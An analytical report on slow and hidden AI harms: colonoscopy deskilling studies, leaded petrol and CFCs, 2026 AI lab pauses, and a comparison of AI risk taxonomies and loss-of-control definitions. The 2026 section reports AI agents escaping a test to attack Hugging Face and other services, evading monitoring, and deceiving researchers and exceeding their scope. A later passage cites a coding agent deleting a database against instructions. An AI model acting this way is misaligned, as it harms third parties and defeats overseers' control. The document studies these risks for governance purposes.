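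AI may not have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The new patients may have differed from the earlier ones in unrecorded ways, and busier doctors may have worked differently. The fall was also largest at the clinics that started with the highest rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

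Another result makes a change in the mix of patients more plausible. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, less often than they had unaided before it was introduced, even though the same software had raised detection by about a fifth in a randomised trial. The drop could be chance. If it is not, either the doctors had lost more skill than the software could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the first explanation and suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with the unaided work of doctors who had got used to it.

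Others have been more cautious. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warning against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in this study.

A Norwegian trial then tested whether any loss of skill would last. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) at least 5 millimetres across.

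| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, on days without AI |

Neither Norwegian group performed significantly worse after the AI was removed. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is consistent with a modest loss but not one as large as the Polish study's central estimate, although the two studies measured different outcomes. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using it. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so they do not come from rival groups.

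If the loss does fade, a hospital whose doctors had used AI for a few months could return to unaided work fairly easily. But the experienced doctors in both studies had learned to work without AI and were recovering an old habit. Doctors who had trained with AI from the start might have nothing to recover, and a hospital full of them would be in the same position as the country with no engineers to run its grid. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes another study, by Okumura and colleagues, as reassuring about the long term. Pedersen and colleagues point out, however, that this study lasted three years and that the doctors may have improved over that time for other reasons.

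### Two slow harms from one chemist

Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, helped create two products that did slow damage around the world. In 1921 he discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, and a few years later he helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which became common in refrigerators and spray cans. Scientists recognised the harm from lead first, but governments dealt with CFCs much faster.

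American filling stations began selling leaded petrol in 1923. In October 1924 five workers at a refinery in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, and in May 1925 the Surgeon General, the federal government's chief public health officer, held a conference on the danger. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had predicted that the harm would grow so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol, and many cars would be able to run only on it, before the public and the government recognised the problem. The manufacturer suspended sales for about a year. The Surgeon General's committee reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban, though it wanted further research, and sales resumed.

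Most of that research came from scientists paid by the industry. The Environmental Protection Agency began to restrict lead in American petrol only in 1973, and lead did not disappear from fuel for road vehicles there until 1996. The United Nations Environment Programme announced in 2021 that Algeria, the last country still selling leaded petrol for cars, had stopped. The remedy worked quickly. In a national health survey, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980. But cleaner petrol could not undo the damage that lead had already done to many children's brains.

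CFCs had been in use for about four decades when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted, in a 1974 paper in *Nature*, that the chemicals would drift up into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported, also in *Nature*, that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, originally agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs. Later amendments ended production in rich countries by 1996 and elsewhere by 2010, with small exemptions.

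| | CFCs | Leaded petrol in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| First sales | About 1930 | 1923 |
| Early warning | 1974 | 1925 |
| Major restrictions begin | 1987 | 1973 |
| Sales or production end | 1996 (rich countries) | 1996 (road vehicles) |
| Years from warning to end | 22 | 71 |

The ozone layer is still recovering because some CFCs stay in the atmosphere for about a century. If present policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica, according to the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022).

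Public agencies and universities measured the ozone layer, whereas for decades the people who studied leaded petrol mostly worked for the companies that sold it. So it is debatable whether officials knew about the harm from lead and failed to act, or had not really recognised it. Part of the 48 years between Henderson's warning and the first restrictions may therefore count as detection delay in the time budget.

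The Montreal Protocol also weakened the barriers that competition and dependence create. It restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, so a country could not easily profit by refusing to join. It gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money to help them switch. The big chemical companies at first resisted restrictions, but they could expect to sell the substitutes. In 1988 DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs. A petrol refiner that gave up lead alone would have had to sell worse fuel or spend more to keep the same quality. Carmakers' interests changed in the 1970s, when they began to fit catalytic converters, which lead ruins.

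Neither case seems to have come close to a point of no return. Governments that acted late could still be effective, because the companies could make other products and governments had kept the power to regulate them. A gradual loss of human influence would be more dangerous if it removed that power.

### The attack on Hugging Face and the pauses of 2026

AI developers faced similar decisions over a few months in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. They also hacked four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although the test should have kept them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

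The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI concedes in its technical report on the incident that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. The company then halted work in its research systems that let its most advanced models run code or reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI says the changes caused great cost and delay, and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power an activity uses. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also began to revise its main safety document, most of which dates from 2023.

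OpenAI paused partly because of the attack and partly because early test results suggested that Astra, which it had not yet released, might have reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI calls "Critical". It is impossible to tell how long the company would have paused because of the attack alone.

In September, another OpenAI model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. Meanwhile, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds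 of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not yet verified the repairs.

OpenAI also scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying that the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later, on 17 November.

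Anthropic, which had dropped its pledge in February, announced a delay of its own on 30 November, moving the start of training for its next model from November to January. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones. Mathur reports that it is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

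Amodei says that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted the delay. Johnson reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) that Amodei may extend it if he is not satisfied with progress by January. But a company can withdraw a voluntary promise, as happened with the pledge.

Investors did not seem to punish Anthropic for stopping first. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence, since shares rise for many reasons, and the real test is whether rivals gain customers or a technical lead over the following year. The blogger Zvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic itself adds to the pressure, because building the most advanced models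 to set a good example also encourages other companies to race.

### Whether people act only after visible events

The cases above only partly fit the common belief that visible disasters prompt action and slow trends do not. If that belief were true, warning shots would be almost the only way to stop a creeping failure, and Narayanan and Kapoor's trust in gradual adaptation would be misplaced.

| Case | What came before the response | Response |
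|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, 1924–1926 | Deaths at a refinery | Sales stopped for about a year, then resumed |
| CFCs in spray cans, 1974–1978 | A scientific prediction | American ban on most uses |
| OpenAI's first pause, 2026 | An attack on other companies, and worrying test results | Two weeks without some training, and new safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Internal tests | OpenAI cancelled the release |
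| Anthropic's delay, 2026 | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks' delay |

The refinery deaths show that a visible event may produce only a brief response. They may even have misdirected attention, because factories could protect their workers from concentrated lead without doing anything about the exhaust fumes that everyone else breathed. Governments can also act against a slow harm without such an event. The clearest example is the American ban on CFCs in spray cans, which came before anyone had found the ozone hole. Even the Montreal Protocol came before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole, although the hole's discovery probably made governments more willing to sign.

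The cancelled release and Anthropic's delay are weaker counterexamples. Both companies acted without a new public disaster, but after months of alarm about the attack on Hugging Face, and it is hard to know what they would have done in a quieter year. Both were also trying to prevent sudden dangers, such as hacking or theft, and their measures would do nothing about doctors losing their skills or managers approving whatever an AI system recommends. Delaying models for a few weeks is also a much smaller step than a society giving up a technology it depends on.

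Five cases could not establish whether noticed failures can usually be reversed, even if all five had turned out the same way. Three of them come from two rival companies within half a year, so they are hardly independent, and what we know of each company's motives comes mainly from the company itself. The choice of cases also biases the result. Suppose institutions quietly correct 70 out of 100 slow harms before they become serious. Those 70 would leave little trace, while historians would write books about the other 30, and a reader of those books would conclude that people always ignore slow harms.

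A fairer test would start from warnings instead of outcomes. Researchers could take every warning that a safety regulator received in a given year, sort them into sudden and gradual harms without knowing what happened next, and then compare how often and how soon the regulator acted. They would also need to record how serious each harm was and how much it would have cost to prevent, since regulators may act faster on sudden harms only because those are cheaper to prevent.

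## How existing risk taxonomies sort these failures

A risk taxonomy sorts dangers into types. Companies and governments use taxonomies to decide which risks to test for, who should deal with each one, and what to report. Slow harms and hidden ones call for different remedies, so a taxonomy's users need to know whether it records pace and visibility.

This is easy to check with two familiar examples. In one, employers openly replace their junior staff with AI over ten years. In the other, an AI coding agent inserts a hidden backdoor that spreads to thousands of companies overnight.

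The employers might instead replace the same staff within a month, which would change only the pace of the harm, or a security team might find the backdoor the next morning, which would change only its visibility. A taxonomy that classifies the altered harm the same way as the original doesn't record the property that changed.

### Taxonomies based on causes

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier documents and classifies them in two ways. Its causal taxonomy records whether people or AI caused the harm, whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. Each question also has an "other" option, which makes 27 possible combinations.

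The category "before or after deployment" records only when a harm happens, not how fast it develops. If employers replace their junior staff with AI, the harm is classed as "after deployment" whether the change takes a month or ten years. A backdoor also gets the same label whether or not anyone finds it.

The repository's domain taxonomy sorts risks into seven areas of harm, such as privacy, misinformation and misuse. The job losses belong under declining employment, and the backdoor probably belongs under security vulnerabilities, which include flaws in software development tools. Each would stay in the same category if its pace or visibility changed.

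Taxonomies lose more information when they sort harms that accumulate across several areas. In Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm", surveillance and manipulation would go under malicious use, the loss of shared trust under misinformation, and unemployment under socioeconomic harm. The repository would contain every part of her scenario, but not her claim that the parts make one another worse. Slattery and colleagues also found some descriptions too broad to classify by cause, such as "damage to political and economic institutions", which is close to what Kasirzadeh fears most. They acknowledge that many risks come from interactions between people and AI, and that existing taxonomies rarely explain these interactions.

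The repository is meant to help people who use the same words for different risks understand one another, not to show how a catastrophe unfolds. For example, "privacy" can refer to an AI model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. Classifying risks by how quickly and visibly they develop doesn't do much to clear up that confusion.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts risks into four categories by their source. "Malicious use" covers people deliberately using AI to do harm, and "AI race" covers competition that pushes companies and countries to take risks. "Organizational risks" are accidents caused by complex systems and poor safety practices, and "rogue AIs" are systems that people cannot control.

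Hendrycks and colleagues put some of the fastest and slowest harms in their overview under the AI race category. In automated warfare, an accident could escalate before anyone could intervene. Competition could also lead companies to automate more and more work, until people were unemployed and dependent on AI. The grouping suits their goal of identifying what to intervene on, because international coordination could ease the competition behind both harms. But an official who knew only the category would not know whether to prepare for a crisis lasting minutes or decades.

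The backdoor raises a different problem, because its category depends on why the agent planted it. It would be malicious use if a criminal had told the agent to plant it, an organizational risk if the agent had made a mistake that its developers should have caught, and a rogue AI if the agent had its own reasons. People can't choose between these categories until they have found and investigated the backdoor. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss concealment under rogue AIs, where a system may appear to be under control when it isn't. An honest system with an unnoticed fault would go in another category, so their scheme has no single place for hidden failures.

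AI governance researchers often use a shorter list of misuse, accidents and structural risks. Misuse and accidents can be traced to a person or group who could have prevented the harm with better motives, more care or more skill. Structural risks arise from incentives and institutions, and there may be nobody to blame. The job losses would be structural, because each employer might be making a reasonable decision.

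Structural harms are often diffuse and delayed, but they can also be fast. The combustion engine, a standard example of a technology with structural effects, contributed both to climate change and to the rapid offensives of the Second World War. Accidents can be slow too. If a bank's AI system had a small fault that made it reject a few good borrowers every week, the damage might take years to become serious. A harm can also be diffuse and still well known, as climate change is. The structural category is useful because it draws attention to decisions made long before anyone deploys a particular system.

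*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers only futures in which AI leads to the deaths of all or almost all humans. It sorts them by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether that was a state, another institution, an individual or an AI system. A scenario that fits several categories goes into the first one that matches. Neither test harm would qualify unless it eventually killed nearly everyone.

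The taxonomy leaves out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, because killings are "more abrupt and thus arguably more time-sensitive to avert". This doesn't quite follow, because sudden deaths may come after a long build-up, and a slow decline may become irreversible early on. Both happen in the taxonomy's own scenario of unintentional extinction. Robots gradually take over work and politics, people lose their influence, and landowners find solar panels more profitable than crops. People protest, but by then they have no power to change anything, and most starve within a few years of the world abandoning agriculture.

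The scenarios vary in how visible the failure is, but this doesn't affect their classification. In the unintentional one, everyone can see the food running out. In the one where AI intends to kill, the systems that govern the world secretly build an economy that doesn't need people, and the survivors don't notice. Critch and Tsimerman wanted to answer people who hear that AI could cause extinction and ask "But how?", and their scenarios can do this without tracking who noticed what. Because they focus on deaths, the taxonomy leaves out a future in which people live comfortably but have permanently lost their influence.

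### Two meanings of speed

One comparison of seven well-known AI takeover stories explicitly includes speed. It distinguishes the stories by whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, whether one system or many take over, and how the systems' goals come to differ from what people want.

Here speed means the speed of AI progress, which is a poor guide to the pace of harm. The second part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* counts as slow because capabilities improve step by step, yet the final collapse might take only days. Critch's "flash economy" counts as fast because several AI systems become far more intelligent than people within months, but its ending is more gradual than that collapse. In the first year, people get free housing and food. By the second, they depend completely on the machines, which then gradually use up what people need to live, as in Critch's production web.

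The researchers discuss when each takeover would become irreversible and how long the world would continue to look good. These questions are closer to pace and visibility as defined here, but neither is one of the variables that distinguish the stories. The comparison was meant to show where writers about takeover disagree, and the speed of AI progress is an important variable for that purpose.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* has seven dimensions and examines six risks.

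| Dimension | What it records |
|---|---|
| Intent | Whether the harm is deliberate |
| Competency | Whether AI does harm by succeeding or by failing |
| Entity | Whether people, AI or both cause the harm |
| Polarity | Whether one agent is responsible or several interact |
| Linearity | Whether the harm follows a direct path or arises from feedback and cascades |
| Reach | Whether the harm spreads to people who were not involved |
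| Order | Whether the harm is direct or a consequence of another effect |

None of these dimensions is speed, yet two of the six risks are "sudden loss of control" and "gradual loss of control". In the sudden version, a single AI system takes control by a fairly direct route. In the gradual version, many agents interact unintentionally through feedback loops. The dimensions therefore separate the two risks by the number of agents and the shape of the causal path, and only the names refer to speed.

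This sorting works as long as single systems act quickly and groups of systems act slowly. An AI system that spent thirty years quietly gaining power by itself would be classified as a sudden loss of control, and a crisis caused by many interacting systems would be classified as gradual even if it lasted only minutes.

The paper's historical example of gradual loss of control is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell and recovered in less than half an hour, temporarily erasing almost $1 trillion in value. The paper uses this example because financial firms had taken years to automate their trading. Their dependence on algorithms grew gradually, but the resulting harm was extremely fast. A market regulator would need to know about both, since slowing the spread of automated trading and halting a crash require different measures.

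The paper notes that earlier researchers have classified harms by timeframe, tangibility and reversibility. It doesn't include these among its own dimensions, though it acknowledges that other dimensions could be useful. The paper uses its dimensions to suggest remedies. For example, it recommends that companies check their customers' identities to prevent deliberate misuse, and that engineers use special methods to study risks with feedback loops. As a result, it suggests no remedies specifically for harms that are slow or hidden.

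### Taxonomies based on damage

In *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) code each failure by who suffered and how, whether anyone intended or could have foreseen it, how hard it would have been to prevent, and the stage of the product's life at which the problem began. They wanted these codes to help people choose a response and to help developers assess risks before a failure occurs.

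Scott and Yampolskiy define a failure as an event in which a system doesn't do what people expect of it, and an error as a condition that may lead to a failure. By this definition, a backdoor that nobody has used is only an error. The AI systems that replace junior staff may not be failing either, because they do exactly what employers bought them for. In practice, Scott and Yampolskiy are more flexible. They count Chinese censorship software as a failure, although it works as intended, because many observers consider its effects on society harmful. The job losses could count as a failure for the same reason.

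Two of their examples show how much the codes leave out. A design flaw in years' worth of Intel chips could let programs read protected memory, and it lay unnoticed in chips around the world. UNU, a system that combines many people's predictions, failed to pick the results of the Kentucky Derby, and anyone watching the race could see that it was wrong.

| | Intel chips | Kentucky Derby |
|---|---|---|
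| Harm | Financial, to companies | Financial, to individuals |
| Intention | Accidental | Accidental |
| Prevention | Very difficult | Very difficult |
| Problem began in | Design | Development |

The last row records when a problem began but not when anyone found it, so a design mistake gets the same code whether a tester catches it or customers live with it for years. Scott and Yampolskiy mention a common claim that fixing an error costs ten times more at each successive stage. If that is right, a design mistake costs 1,000 times as much to fix in operation, three stages later, as in design.

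*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, instead measures how bad a failure is. It places loss-of-control scenarios on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people the scenario affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system and the harmful process it has started.

| Category | Severity and persistence |
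|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that people can easily contain |
| Bounded loss of control | Great harm that people can contain with difficulty |
| Strict loss of control | Maximum and permanent harm, such as human extinction |

A review of 130 works found 40 scenarios involving loss of control, but only 12 were specific enough to estimate the economic damage. Eight of these involved bounded loss of control and four involved strict loss of control. Persistence seems related to pace, since a harm that is hard to stop may last a long time, but fast harms can also be hard to stop. For example, a virus that spread around the world in a week might be very persistent, while a ten-year decline in hiring could end quickly if governments subsidised junior jobs.

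The graph tells readers even less about persistence than the definition suggests. Stix and colleagues had too little information to estimate it separately, so they used the same estimate of economic damage for both axes. They converted damage in dollars to a score with the formula

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\log_{10}(\text{damage})}{\log_{10}(5.5 \times 10^{14})}.$$

They set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion in damage, which scores 62 on both axes. The score is the same whether the damage takes a day or ten years. They chose economic damage because figures are available and officials already use similar thresholds, and they invite other researchers to find a better measure.

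Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment because its uncertain nature doesn't suit their method. Economic damage would be a particularly poor measure of it, since there might be no economic loss if people lost their influence while output kept growing, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Damage is also hard to measure for an undiscovered backdoor. A scenario writer can specify how much damage the backdoor will eventually do, but an official facing a real one would see none until someone used it.

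The report recognises the difficulty, calling loss of control a potential "creeping problem" because people may be unable to tell when they lost control. It also suggests that some minor deviations may be early signs of something worse. Its categories are meant to help officials prepare for serious emergencies without treating every chatbot failure as one, but the threshold they set could also lead officials to dismiss the small incidents that the report says may be warnings.

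### Official definitions of loss of control

Two official texts are especially influential. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews the evidence on risks from general-purpose AI. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI helps developers comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation where one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The 2025 edition instead used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues had pointed out that this left it unclear whether the definition covered cases where people could regain control only at enormous cost, which the 2026 definition does cover.

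A slow loss of control can meet this definition, and the report says that scenarios vary in how quickly they develop. An unnoticed loss can too, because a system may be outside everyone's control before anyone realises. But people could apply the definition only after discovering the problem, and they might not know how costly regaining control would be until they tried.

It is less clear how to classify a slow loss in which every AI system obeys, as in the ministry whose staff can no longer draft or check a regulation without AI. The minister can still give the system instructions, so the system is not obviously outside anyone's control. The report also identifies three conditions for loss of control: AI systems must be able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability harmfully, and operate where they have the opportunity to do so. An obedient drafting system lacks the harmful tendency,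 so much of what Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment seems to fall outside the report's definition.

The EU Code, as quoted by Stix and colleagues, refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition doesn't specify pace or awareness, so slow and unnoticed losses both qualify in principle. The ministry comes closer to meeting it. Its staff could technically switch the system off, but the ministry would then be unable to do its work. Whether they have lost the "ability" depends on whether the word covers only what is technically possible or also what is practical. The definition also concerns a single model, so it is hard to apply to harms that arise from many models together when each follows its instructions.

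Read literally, the Code's definition of loss of control covers some small failures that have already happened. Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that deleted a company's database after being explicitly told not to change anything. They doubt that the Code's drafters meant to include such cases, because the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely.

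Under the Code, developers consider pace when deciding which other risks are systemic, but mainly when the pace is high. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* lists "high velocity" among the characteristics that inform this decision, along with harm that compounds or is difficult to reverse. A slow harm could still qualify for either of the last two reasons, but its slowness would never help it qualify, even if that was why nobody had noticed it.

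Other definitions fit slow losses better. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) explicitly includes "passively ceding control" as well as AI systems actively undermining it. The ministry's gradual reliance on AI could therefore count as a loss of control if the ministry had no clear way to regain its independence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without AI gaining it, because enough disruption could leave nobody in control. That would cover the collapse Kasirzadeh describes, even if no AI system had ever disobeyed an instruction.

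Definitions also determine which failures people plan for. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the International AI Safety Report's definition because that definition limits emergency planning to the most serious cases. The paper bases its planning on whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and counts the complete marginalisation of humanity, as well as extinction, among the impossible cases. This is a sensible way to plan a response to a known incident, but someone has to recognise a creeping loss of control as an incident before the plan can begin.

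### How the taxonomies compare

The table shows which properties each taxonomy or official text uses to sort or define risks. "No" means the source doesn't use the property this way, though it may discuss it.

| Taxonomy or text | Sorts or defines by | Records pace? | Records visibility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues, causal | Cause, intent, before or after deployment | No | No |
| Slattery and colleagues, domain | Area of harm | No | No |
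| Hendrycks and colleagues | Source of danger | No | No |
| Misuse, accident and structural risk | Whose choices could prevent the harm | No, though structural harms are often delayed | No, though structural harms are often diffuse |
| Variables for takeover stories | Jump in capabilities, number of systems, goals | Pace of AI progress only | No |
| Scott and Yampolskiy | Consequences, intention, preventability, stage of origin | No | No |
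| *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* | Seven dimensions | Only in the names of two risks | No |
| Critch and Tsimerman | Intent to kill and who holds it | Only by excluding some slow extinctions | No |
| Stix and colleagues | Severity and persistence | No | No |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Lack of control and cost of regaining it | No, but says it varies | No |
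| EU Code | Ability to direct, modify or shut down a model | High speed helps identify other systemic risks | No |

Visibility may be missing partly because most of these taxonomies sort descriptions of harm, and whoever writes a description already knows what happened. Critch and Tsimerman describe a secret bioweapons programme that no government in the story has discovered, and classify it by who intended to kill. People living through the same events would have to find the programme first. Visibility would also be hard to record as a single "yes" or "no" because it depends on who is looking. The backdoor might be obvious to a specialist who inspected the code but invisible to every company that installed it.

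A single harm can develop at several speeds. The Flash Crash took minutes, but the dependence on automated trading behind it took years to build up. A taxonomy that recorded only one of these speeds could mislead its users more than one that recorded neither.

How much these gaps matter depends on what people use the taxonomies for. A researcher looking for every paper on AI and employment can use Slattery and colleagues' repository without knowing how fast jobs will disappear. A safety regulator who used it to decide how often to inspect hospitals would have to investigate separately how fast and how visibly each risk develops. The regulator might not realise this, because a list of 1,725 risks looks complete.

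## Whether pace and visibility should be categories or attributes

A taxonomy of AI risks could make slow and hidden failures separate categories, or it could record pace and visibility as attributes of every risk. A library uses both methods: it shelves each book under one category, and its catalogue records attributes such as language and length for every book. The choice for AI risks affects which ones a regulator considers together, and so which remedies it is likely to think of.

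### What a good classification must do

Two people who classify the same risk should get the same answer. Otherwise, a rise in the number of hidden risks might only mean that someone new classified them. Agreement is hard when the question calls for judgement. Scott and Yampolskiy admit that their codes for intention and preventability are unavoidably subjective to some degree.

A classification also needs a place for every case and should separate cases that need different remedies. With a single category called "AI risks", everyone would classify cases the same way and nothing would be left out, but the scheme wouldn't help anyone decide what to do. Adding categories makes a scheme more useful for choosing remedies but makes people more likely to disagree about where a case belongs.

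Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* sorts catastrophes along two axes, both chosen with remedies in mind. The first is how powerful the AI is, because this gives a rough idea of how long people have to prepare. The second is whose actions cause the harm, because this indicates whether prevention should target scientists, governments, society as a whole or the AI itself. Pace and visibility must be judged the same way, by whether they help people choose what to do.

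### Five cases and four options

The five cases below are invented. In the third, assume that economists agree AI is the cause, which in reality they dispute.

| Case | What happens | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Overt attack | An AI system shuts down a country's ports, and operators know within minutes. | Disconnect it and restore the ports |
| Late discovery | An AI agent copies a company's customer records in an hour. Staff find out five months later, after criminals have used them. | Search access logs routinely |
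| Job losses | AI replaces office workers over ten years, and official statistics show it. | Retrain workers, or tax and share the gains |
| Narrowed judgement | People who consult a chatbot every day gradually consider fewer points of view, though every reply looks harmless. | Study users over a long period |
| Dormant flaw | Hundreds of companies adopt a model over three years. Then rare conditions make all their systems fail on the same day. | Test in unusual conditions and keep backups |

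The simplest classification has one category for failures that are slow or unnoticed. A more detailed one could have separate categories for creeping and inconspicuous failures, or record pace and visibility as attributes of every risk. The most detailed option divides each risk into the stages of a causal pathway and records both attributes at every stage.

| Case | Merged category | Two categories | Two attributes | Causal pathway |
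|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt attack | Outside | Neither | Fast, visible | Hidden preparation, then a fast, visible attack |
| Late discovery | Inside | Inconspicuous | Fast, hidden | Fast, hidden theft, then visible fraud |
| Job losses | Inside | Creeping | Slow, visible | Slow, visible job losses, then a hidden loss of expertise |
| Narrowed judgement | Inside | Both | Slow, hidden | Slow, hidden change, perhaps ending in a visible crisis |
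| Dormant flaw | Inside | Inconspicuous | Fast, hidden | Slow, hidden spread, then fast, visible failure |

### One merged category

A merged category would be easy to explain. It also makes sense because slow failures often go unnoticed, and organisations that wait for an alarm are likely to neglect both slow and inconspicuous failures. The "creeping crisis" of Boin and colleagues is a similar concept. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* also treats gradual development and low visibility together, to persuade people that less visible harms deserve serious attention. If a government created one team for failures that set off no alarm, the team might handle risks that nobody is currently responsible for.

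But the team would soon find that its cases had little in common. One would require searching access logs to catch a thief, and another would require retraining people who had lost their jobs. The team would need security specialists for the first and economists for the second, and it could not tell from the category which experts a case required.

The label "slow and unnoticed failures" is also ambiguous. Some people would apply it to failures with either property, and others only to failures with both. On the stricter reading, only the narrowed judgement would clearly qualify. The category would exclude the job losses and the late discovery, even though it was meant to draw attention to cases like them.

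### Two separate categories

Disaster agencies already separate slow harms from sudden ones. UNDRR's *Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction*, a 2017 United Nations glossary, defines a slow-onset disaster as one that "emerges gradually over time", such as drought or sea-level rise. A sudden-onset disaster, such as an earthquake or a chemical explosion, begins with an event that appears "quickly or unexpectedly". The distinction is useful because it affects the response. The Platform on Disaster Displacement's *Key definitions* explain that slow-onset disasters leave more time to plan evacuations, while sudden ones often require urgent humanitarian aid.

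The phrase "quickly or unexpectedly" mixes pace with surprise. Suppose a river wears away a bridge's foundations for twenty years without anyone noticing, and the bridge then falls. One official might call this slow-onset because the damage was gradual, and another might call it sudden-onset because nobody expected the collapse. The dormant flaw would cause the same disagreement.

UNDRR also distinguishes small disasters from large ones and frequent disasters from infrequent ones. A flash flood can be sudden, small and frequent, so speed of onset works more like an attribute than a category. This supports recording the pace of failures, but gives less support to a separate category for creeping ones.

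For AI, two categories would at least separate the job losses from the late discovery. The trouble comes with the narrowed judgement, which is both creeping and inconspicuous. Suppose that a register lists 40 creeping risks and 30 inconspicuous ones, and that 20 risks appear in both lists. The number of different risks is

$$40 + 30 - 20 = 50,$$

but someone who added up the lists would report 70. A government that set aside money for every entry would pay for 20 of the risks twice.

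A rule could prevent this, for instance by putting each risk in the first category that fits, as Critch and Tsimerman do with their scenarios. But the narrowed judgement would then count only as creeping, and officials might try to slow it before anyone had found a way to detect it. Adding a category for risks that are both creeping and inconspicuous, and another for risks that are neither, would cover every case exactly once, but the four categories would just be the four combinations of two attributes.

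### Two attributes for every risk

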